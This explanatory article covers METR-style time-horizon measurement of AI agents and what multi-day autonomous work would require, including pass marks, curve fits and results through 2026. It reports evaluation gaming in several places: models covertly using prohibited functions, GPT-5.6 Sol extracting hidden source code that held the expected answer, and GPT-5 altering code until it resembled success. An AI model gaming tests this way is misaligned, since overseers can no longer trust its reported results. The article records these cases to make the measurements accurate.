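# Multi-day autonomous task completion as a test of AI research autonomy

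## The requirement and what would count as meeting it

Multi-day autonomous task completion is an AI system's ability to finish, without supervision, work that would take a skilled person several days. Much scientific research consists of work that takes at least that long, so forecasters treat this ability as a sign of how close AI systems are to doing research on their own.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists six properties of what it calls "powerful AI". One is that people can give the system "tasks that take hours, days, or weeks to complete", which it then does on its own "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary". Under the other five, the system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, has every interface available to a person working remotely, and can control robots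 and laboratory equipment through a computer, though it has no body. There is also enough computing power to run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

Amodei repeats the list in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In the later essay he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or much further. He added that Anthropic might be only one to two years from the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next. That forecast depends heavily on the autonomy property, since building a new model is itself a long research project.

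Amodei was writing an essay, not a test protocol, so a judge would have to settle several details before testing a system. "Hours, days, or weeks" most naturally means that the system should handle the whole range, including weeks, though on the most generous reading a system that handles tasks of a few hours already qualifies. The standard of a smart employee is also lower than the one Amodei sets elsewhere in the list, where he wants skill beyond that of the most capable humans in everything a person can do through a computer. Someone testing autonomy by itself can reasonably hold the system to the employee's standard of competent, complete work. Amodei also gave no success rate or price, and he did not say whose working time the weeks measure.

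### Agents and their two clocks

The systems that might meet the requirement are agents, which are AI models that use tools in a loop, acting, seeing the result and acting again. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, memory and instructions and manages the loop. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) treats the model and scaffold together as the agent, so a test score applies to the combination. The paper comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and publishes the best-known measurements of task length. According to METR's web page for those measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff prepare each test by trying the new model on a small set of practice tasks, choosing a scaffold that suits it and fixing failures caused by the setup.

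The length of a task can mean human time, which is how long a skilled person needs for it, or running time, which is how long the agent works on it. Evaluators measure human time by paying experts to attempt the task and recording how long they take. These recorded attempts are the human baseline. Kwa and colleagues gathered more than 800 of them, totaling 2,529 hours, from people with about five years of relevant experience on average. They had no baseline for 21 of their tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

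Only the time a human would need is a measure of a task's difficulty. Suppose a company's nightly sales report has stopped adding up, and an engineer new to the code would find and fix the fault in two hours. An agent misreads the error, rewrites a module that worked, waits for the tests, undoes the change and tries something else, reaching the right fix after 30 hours. It has still completed a two-hour task. Its running time is no evidence that it could manage a job that would take the engineer most of a week, and if anything the detour counts against it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that failures can expand a task from 20 operations to 80, so a long run is often the result of mistakes.

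Anthropic advertised 30 hours of continuous software engineering by its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR measured the same model's time horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes, meaning that it should succeed half the time on tasks that take humans that long. The two figures don't conflict, because Anthropic did not claim that the model had done 30 hours of human work. But a commenter on tdko's shortform, a LessWrong thread that followed METR's results, asked how useful the 30-hour figure was, given that anyone can make a model "work" for 30 hours by slowing it down.

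A task that would take a person a week still counts as a week-long task if an agent finishes it overnight. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up.

### Where the yardstick came from

The idea of ranking AI by length of task began as a question about the cost of training. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. One factor in her estimate was the horizon length, roughly the amount of experience, in subjective time, that goes into one data point of training. A model that learns to write grammatical English gets its feedback almost word by word. A model that learned to run a company might have to act for years before anyone could tell whether it had done well. Cotra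 multiplied three quantities:

training computation = (computation per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per horizon) × (number of horizons needed)

Her median for the neural network scenarios ranged from about 10^31 to about 10^38 operations, depending on the middle term, horizon length. She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Amodei was one of her two technical advisors, though she said the conclusions were her own. However, her horizon length concerns the computation needed to train a system, and nobody can measure it by testing the finished system.

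Three years later, Richard Ngo (2023) applied the idea to finished systems in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He preferred a scale to a single threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He called a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets time t to do the job. A one-second AGI recognises objects and answers trivia. A one-hour AGI sits exams and does most tasks in office jobs, and a one-day AGI runs scientific experiments and reviews papers. A one-month AGI makes novel discoveries and supervises large projects, and a one-year AGI does practically everything. Ngo judged the systems of the time to be one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being one-hour AGIs.

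Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the proposal and name Cotra among those with similar concepts. They made it measurable by timing paid experts, testing agents, and fitting a curve that gives the time horizon. This version is much weaker than Ngo's, though headlines tend to confuse the two. An agent with a 40-hour time horizon should succeed at half of the 40-hour tasks in one collection, most of them software tasks, whereas a 40-hour AGI in Ngo's sense would beat most experts at most things that take them a week.

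### Whose week

The comparison with an employee suggests that "weeks" refers to the time a person would need for the work, not the AI's running time. Measuring by running time would make the requirement much more demanding. Powerful AI in Amodei's sense works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, so forty hours of its running time would equal 400 to 4,000 hours of human work, or roughly ten weeks to two years.

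Human time also differs from calendar time. A researcher who starts a training run on Monday and reads the results three weeks later has done perhaps two days of work. An agent shows very little by waiting out the rest. It's cleaner to count only working hours, at 8 per day, 40 per week and about 167 per month (the figure Kwa and colleagues use).

A task's length also depends on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. So a task that takes a contractor 40 hours may take someone who knows the project two to eight hours. METR advises readers to think of its tasks as work for a new hire or a freelancer with little or no background. Amodei's phrase "smart employee" could mean that new hire or a colleague who has been there for five years. Newcomers'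 times are the practical choice because nearly all the data use them, but they set a more lenient standard.

Even newcomers differ from one another. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then mean anything from 17 to 92 hours, so a difference of a few hours is too small to decide whether a system passes.

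### How often the agent must succeed

Two arguments support requiring a success rate of only 50%, even though that looks too low by the standard we would apply to an employee. The first is that a 50% horizon is the easiest to measure. METR explains that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a handful of broken tasks could spoil the result. The second is that skilled people failed about as often. Of the 558 human attempts that Kwa and colleagues recorded on their two collections of longer tasks, only 286 (51%) succeeded, though the participants were skilled and mostly from highly ranked universities. They were working quickly on unfamiliar problems, so one shouldn't make too much of the figure, but perfection is clearly the wrong standard for tasks of this kind.

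The choice between 50% and 80% success rates still changes the answer a great deal. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the ratio at about four. An agent that just reaches 50% on 40-hour tasks would therefore reach 80% only on tasks of about seven to ten hours. To reach 80% on 40-hour tasks, an agent would need a 50% horizon of 160 to 240 hours, which is a month or more of human work.

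A 50% success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. A manager who could tell in advance which tasks the model always completes could rely on it for those, but without that knowledge someone has to check all of its work.

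### Which tasks

For anyone interested in research, the choice between checkable tasks and judgment tasks probably matters most. METR's main collection consists of checkable tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a newcomer can understand from the instructions alone and a program can score. Judgment tasks have no clear, fast feedback, and experts have to assess the results. Research contains plenty of both. For example, a program can check whether a training script runs, but deciding whether the experiment was worth running takes judgment.

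METR has begun to test the second kind. Its November 2026 update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Amodei did not restrict the kind of task. In his 2024 essay he asked readers to picture a "virtual biologist" who designs and runs experiments and invents methods, and he rejected the narrower picture of a tool for analysing data. Passing only checkable software tasks would fall well short of that.

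The kind of task can affect the result far more than any other choice a judge makes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success that he inferred from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google found in their internal work. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 40-hour horizon on the benchmark would therefore correspond to little more than one hour on OpenAI's internal work. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because Naam reconstructed the benchmark figures and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, but the gap would still be very wide if either ratio were off by a factor of two or three.

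How precisely a task is specified also matters. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she had joined METR, Cotra (2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. But she thought agents were already past 100 hours on certain extremely well-specified tasks, such as writing a C compiler. A C compiler is a large program with an exact description of what it must do, which few research projects have.

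Ngo's readers raised a similar objection in 2023. One commenter argued that summarising a 10,000-page book and spending a month on original research into a new laser sensor are both one-month tasks, but that language models would soon do the first and never the second. Ngo conceded that models would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he still expected the gaps to be shorter than people would think without his framework. How much we can infer about research from a result on software depends on whether he was right.

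### Questions, rescues and cost

Amodei's wording allows the agent to ask for clarification, which is sensible because a good employee who doesn't know whether the client wants last year's figures included will ask. Without a limit, though, a researcher could steer the whole project through a series of answers. A workable rule is that the agent must raise the question itself, and the answer may contain only what the person wants or a fact that only that person has. An intervention is a human correction, instruction or rescue during a task that someone has handed over, such as having to point out that the script is reading the wrong column. Under the strict marks, an intervention means the agent has failed the task. OpenAI's goal of an AI "research intern" sounds more forgiving, since interns get a lot of supervision.

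In most benchmarks, the agent can't ask anyone questions, which can distort the result. One user in tdko's thread said that when his instructions rested on a false assumption, GPT-5 would work for a long time and change his code until it had something that resembled success, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would usually stop and ask. He preferred stopping to ask but suspected that it scored worse on METR's tests. If he was right, an agent can lose points on a benchmark for doing what Amodei described.

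Ngo left cost out of his definition. He expected the bottleneck to be whether a system can do a task at all, and thought that any system able to do it would nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. METR limits running time and tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and then checks that the token limit was generous enough. A judge should at least note the price, because money can buy repeated attempts. If a program can recognise the right answer, an agent that succeeds half the time can try again. Judging by the GPT-5 figures, retries help less than one would hope. The model failed a third of the tasks on every attempt, so retries could raise its success rate from about half to two thirds at best. They help even less on a judgment task, since an expert has to read every attempt to find the good one.

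### One task or a thousand

On its web page, METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, not as doing a 1,000-hour task. A thousand people could solve one each and finish within the hour, because no problem requires anything learned from the others. Searching ten million words for a single fact can be divided up in the same way. The typical long task in METR's sense is repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what came before.

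By that standard, many projects that look long may consist of shorter tasks. Cotra argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Splitting an hour of debugging among several people is nearly hopeless, and a day's work divides badly. A month's work divides fairly well, and a team practically has to break up anything that takes years. She suggests that most large software projects are perhaps just collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the individual tasks, and thresholds beyond "weeks" would not matter.

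Cotra doubts that splitting up a long project would fully work. She suggests that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the whole picture might itself take two months. Her candidate for a long task that truly can't be divided is a mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture. This difficulty seems greater in research than in software, because researchers often learn what the pieces are only by doing the work. In mathematics, finding the right way to divide a problem is often the hard part. So a judge should ask whether a team of strangers could have divided up a long task on the first morning, because if they could, the task is only as long as its longest piece.

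### Five pass marks

These choices allow many possible tests, but five are enough to show the range. All five measure task length by the time a skilled person new to the project would need, count the result of a single run, and require one connected task. None limits cost. Forty hours is the least demanding reading of "weeks", and taking the plural literally would raise it to eighty.

Mark E, the strictest, is still some way below the milestones that forecasters use for full automation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets its "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone at roughly the point where a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. An agent could pass mark E on projects that people chose for it and still be useless at choosing the next one.

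| Mark | Kind of task | Human time | Success rate | Help allowed | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Checkable software tasks | 8 hours | 50% | None | Anything longer than a working day |
| B | Checkable software tasks | 40 hours | 50% | None | Reliability, and all work that a program cannot score |
| C | Checkable software tasks | 40 hours | 80% | None | All work that a program cannot score |
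| D | Research tasks that experts assess | 40 hours | 50% | Answers to the agent's own clarifying questions; no intervention | Reliability |
| E | Research tasks that experts assess | 40 hours | 80% | Answers to the agent's own clarifying questions; no intervention | Projects of several weeks or months, and the choice of what to study |

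## Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

METR still measures time horizons much as Kwa and colleagues did in 2025, though it has since enlarged the task set and corrected a mistake in the curve fitting.

### The tasks

The tasks come from three collections. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions", single-step questions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password (the answer is credentials.txt). Kwa and colleagues wrote these to measure old models such as GPT-3, which failed all the longer tasks.

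HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies most of the rest, with tasks that take people about one minute to 30 hours. Each consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. In a one-minute task, the agent looks up a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a nine-minute task, it finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it gets examples of data in two formats, works out the conversion rules and writes a script that applies them. In an eight-hour task, it speeds up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor, aiming for a thirtyfold gain without breaking anything.

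RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. In one, someone has scrambled the table a language model uses to represent words, and the agent must recover as much of the model's performance as it can. In another, the agent has to predict the best settings for a large training run while experimenting only with much smaller ones. These problems are the closest in the suite to research because the agent has to choose and interpret experiments, but somebody else has picked the question and written the program that scores the answer.

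In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also fixed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train on them.

Nearly every task in the suite involves programming. David Rein of METR, who led the development of HCAST, said in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that software, cybersecurity and AI research matter most to the dangers METR studies. AI developers concentrate on the same areas, and a program can check the answers. He accepted that choosing these tasks could make AI look more capable than it is at other work.

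### Timing the experts

People who attempt HCAST tasks work in the same computer environment as the agents but may not use AI tools. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn a bonus for succeeding and another for being faster than the others. METR staff time the shortest questions with a special web app, because the usual setup can add tens of seconds.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times experts took when they succeeded, which is found by multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the task length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because some people take far longer than everyone else and would dominate an ordinary average. In a January 2026 note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors estimated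 that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

RE-Bench instead fixes the time at eight hours and measures the score. An agent passes if it matches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR leaves contractors' failed attempts out of the average time for each task. Its payment scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and switch to tasks they expected to pay more, so many of the failures are weak evidence of difficulty. Excluding failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise agents' horizons by 28–47%.

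Timing only the people who succeed also removes most of the effect of expertise. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 on paper and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, though far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wanted to factor expertise out. He said models could already answer questions that defeat nearly everyone but still failed at slightly complicated errands, and he thought the number of actions a task requires came closer to measuring what they lacked. A long horizon is therefore evidence that an agent can sustain a long piece of work. It doesn't show whether the agent can do work that few people could do at all, which is equally important for research.

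### Running the agents

METR now launches six independent runs per task, down from the eight Kwa and colleagues used. Each run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches its time or token limit. The software around the model makes some difference. When METR moved to a new testing platform, it ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the old tasks on both platforms and got horizons of 122 and 164 minutes, though the uncertainty on each figure was much larger than the difference between them.

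METR then scores every run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For the others, METR sets a threshold, which in HCAST is the target score that the human experts were also trying to reach.

An agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which evaluators call reward hacking, so some passes don't count. In one RE-Bench task, for example, some models have indirectly used prohibited programming functions in ways the scorer can't detect. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and then several people review them and decide the score. Setting up the model, restarting broken runs and reviewing the results typically takes at least one to two weeks.

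### From pass rates to a horizon

METR now has a length for every task and, for each agent, a success rate on every task. Agents pass nearly all of the shortest tasks and few of the longest, with a great deal of scatter in between. Through these points METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and b are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each time t doubles, the odds of success shrink by a factor of exp(b).

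Similar tasks come in families, such as crosswords of different sizes, and METR reduces their weight so that one large family can't dominate the result. A family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones. METR estimates the margin of error by repeating the whole fit thousands of times on random resamplings of families, tasks and runs. The margins are wide. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% range from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours.

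On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten hours to twenty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the data determine how difficulty for an AI rises with human time. The assumption held fairly well except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. How people spend their time on short tasks may partly explain this. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Fithian's result matters more for the early history of the trend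 than for multi-day work, which is well above the 2-to-30-minute range.

### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon METR had published by March 2026, though newer models have since overtaken it. That month METR (2026) explained that it had just fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made every agent's curve slightly too shallow. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes. METR lists the model's 80% horizon as 1 hour 16 minutes, after an adjustment that raised it by 9% from about 1 hour 10 minutes. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also give 1 hour 10 minutes for the most advanced model of the time.

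Those two horizons determine the whole curve. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so at the 80% horizon the formula requires that

b × log2(h/t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The 50% horizon is about 10.3 times the 80% horizon, and log2 of 10.3 is 3.36, so b comes to about 0.41. (METR works in natural logarithms, where the same slope is about 0.60.) Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. The predicted success rate is 50% at 12 hours, 40% at 24 hours and about 30% at 48 hours. A 40-hour task is 1.74 doublings beyond the horizon, which gives

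P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.41 × 1.74)) ≈ 33%

The same reasoning converts a 50% horizon into the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(ln 2 / b)

An agent that finishes a third of all week-long tasks would be fairly close to mark B, which requires finishing half. However, the 33% figure comes from extending the curve past the data, since METR's suite contained no task longer than 30 hours. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

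The extension is also surprisingly sensitive to results on the shortest tasks. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the agent's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. With those figures, predicted success on a 40-hour task drops from 33% to about 20%. The logistic curve allows for almost no failures on trivial tasks, so even occasional ones flatten the whole curve and raise predicted success on long tasks.

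### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* An agent has the same chance of failing in every unit of task length, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. Success then halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

With a 12-hour 50% horizon, the risk of failure is about 5.6% for each hour of human time in the task. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 of the 50% horizon, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be about 3.9 hours, more than three times METR's figure. A 40-hour task is 3.3 half-lives long, so the agent would finish about 10% of such tasks.

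In its March analysis, METR also tried alternatives to its own curve, including a logistic curve with a single slope shared by all agents and a Weibull curve. The Weibull curve extends the constant-risk model by letting the risk rise or fall as the task gets longer. The table gives the success rates each curve implies for Opus 4.6, calculated from METR's published horizons.

| Human time of the task | METR's logistic curve | Logistic with shared slope | Weibull | Constant risk |
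|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 86% | 81% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 51% | 56% | 63% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 21% | 27% | 10% |
| 167 hours | 17% | 8% | 7% | 0.006% |

The curves roughly agree at one working day but are far apart at one month, where the constant-risk model predicts about one success in 16,000 attempts. METR compared its fitted curves by using each to predict results on task families it had left out of the fit. The shared-slope logistic did best, and the Weibull did about as well as METR's standard curve. The Weibull figures for Opus 4.6 imply that the risk per hour falls considerably as tasks get longer, so they don't support a constant risk for this model. Still, METR thinks that errors in the human completion times make its curves too flat. The true decline is probably steeper than METR's standard curve, though perhaps not as steep as Ord's.

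In Ord's model, a 40-hour task is equivalent to four 10-hour tasks that must all succeed. Opus 4.6 would pass each with a probability of 56%, and all four with a probability of 10%. METR's curve gives it 53% on a 10-hour task, which implies 8% for four in a row, but the same curve gives 33% for a single 40-hour task. If METR's curve is right, a long task is easier than a chain of short ones. The risk of failure may fall during a long task because the agent notices and repairs its own errors. Alternatively, long tasks may be a mixture of some that the agent does well and others that it can't do at all, in which case the average success rate falls slowly even if the risk within each task is constant. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on most tasks near its horizon suggest that the mixture is at least part of the explanation.

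If the explanation is that agents repair their mistakes, an agent should have a decent chance at most week-long projects. If the mixture is responsible, the outcome depends mostly on which project the agent is given.

The two models also give different estimates of how far an agent like Opus 4.6 is from passing mark C, though not mark B. Mark B requires raising the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 40, which takes 1.7 doublings under either model. Mark C requires 80% success at 40 hours. Under Ord's constant-risk model, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 124 hours, or 3.4 doublings. Under METR's curve, with the slope for Opus 4.6, it would need about 410 hours, or 5.1 doublings. Ord's model therefore gives Opus 4.6 a lower chance of finishing a week's work, but implies that its successors would do so reliably sooner.

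### What a horizon does not mean

An agent's horizon varies with the type of task, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all two-hour jobs. It also doesn't measure how long the agent runs. When METR applied the same method to tasks that require using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

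Even within software, the time a task takes a human can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs with real prices. One would expect better-paid jobs to take people longer and models to fail at them more often, and the note's author didn't know why there was no correlation.

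An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent matches a person who has eight hours. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human experts, whom METR paid for up to eight hours per task, and got a horizon of only about an hour and a half. They consider that figure artificially low, mainly because the experts had an incentive to give up, and they advise against comparing it directly with the agents' horizons.

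An expert who already knows the project is a much harder standard for an agent to match than one who is new to it. METR's contractors were much slower than its own staff on some programming jobs, the simplest of which was to write short comments in ten files. A maintainer finished it in less than five minutes and a contractor took 93 minutes. Models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, failed in all of their runs, about 30 in total. The contractors often didn't know the tools. The models had that knowledge but handled the surrounding context of a working codebase poorly, whereas the maintainer already knew it. METR's ordinary tasks avoid this problem by requiring as little context as possible. A researcher in the third month of a project depends on context constantly, so a horizon measured on self-contained tasks probably overstates how much of that researcher's work an agent could take over.

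A manager also can't delegate every task shorter than the horizon to an agent. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. According to the January note, doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs human help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

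### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

For work like that, a 99% horizon would be far more useful than a 50% one, but even the 80% horizon depends partly on the 50% fit. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so an agent's improvement on very hard tasks can lower its 80% horizon. The January note recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

According to the same note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, whereas METR has 228 across all lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, no agent could score above 98%, and the measured 99% horizon of every model would be zero.

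Putting 99% into the formulas anyway gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 20 seconds on METR's curve and about 10 minutes on Ord's.

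## The measured record from 2024 to 2026

The longest 50% horizon METR has reported for a public model rose from about four minutes in early 2024 to 27 hours in November 2026. The table lists the models that best show this increase and the task suite used for each measurement.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | Time Horizon 1.1 |
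| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes | 29 seconds | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | — | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | Time Horizon 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | Time Horizon 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | — | Time Horizon 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1 |
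| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At the limit of the suite, about 16 hours | — | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | — | Time Horizon 2 |

Horizons grew unevenly. Claude 3 Opus scored no better than GPT-4 had a year earlier, but the best horizon then grew fifteenfold in eleven months. The 80% horizon has recently grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon, while Opus 4.6's was only about a tenth, partly because the model occasionally failed trivial tasks.

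The later entries are also much less certain than the earlier ones. METR's first 95% range for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR didn't believe the upper bound, which it attributed to a shortage of long tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* pointed out that the model had passed a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours but about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours. Longer tasks aren't easier, and each group had few tasks, so the pattern probably reflects which tasks were included. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours and says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

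The record contains few measurements from between May and November 2026. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and its warning about measurements above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but found that the horizon depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. By then, METR had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

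### Three suites

METR built the first suite, Time Horizon 1.0, for its March 2025 paper. The tasks that determined the results mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Those tasks were long enough to measure the best agents when their horizon was one hour, but by the end of 2025 they were nearly too short.

In January 2026, METR released *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and gave 53 a new description, a new human time or both. The additional long tasks brought the upper limits of the ranges closer to the time-horizon estimates. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate under the old suite to 2.3 times under the new one. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, one fewer than in the old suite, and used estimated human times for the other 26.

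The November 2026 update introduced the third suite, Time Horizon 2, which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on the update, notes that most of the suite's human completion times are also estimates. Using estimates is understandable because paying several experts to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, but it makes the task lengths behind the 27-hour figure less certain than those behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour figure.

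A model's measured time horizon depends on the tasks used to test it. When METR retested older models on Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. (METR originally announced 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.) Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Comparing the old figure for GPT-5 with the new one for Opus 4.5 gives a 2.3-fold increase between the two models, but the increase was 2.1-fold on the old suite and 1.5-fold on the new one.

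A model's published time horizon can change even when the task suite stays the same. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes, then lowered it to just under 12 hours in March 2026 after correcting its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the correction affected older models less, so uncorrected figures slightly exaggerate recent growth. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* lists corrected figures of about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 5.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That makes three published horizons for Opus 4.5, all between 4.8 and 5.4 hours. Those revisions are tiny compared with the margin of error on any of the three figures, unlike the change in GPT-5's score.

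### How fast the horizon doubles

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date. The estimate depends on the task suite and even more on the first model included in the fit.

| Published | Models used | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | Time Horizon 1.0 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
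| January 2026 | Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 10-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Up to November 2026 | Time Horizon 2 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

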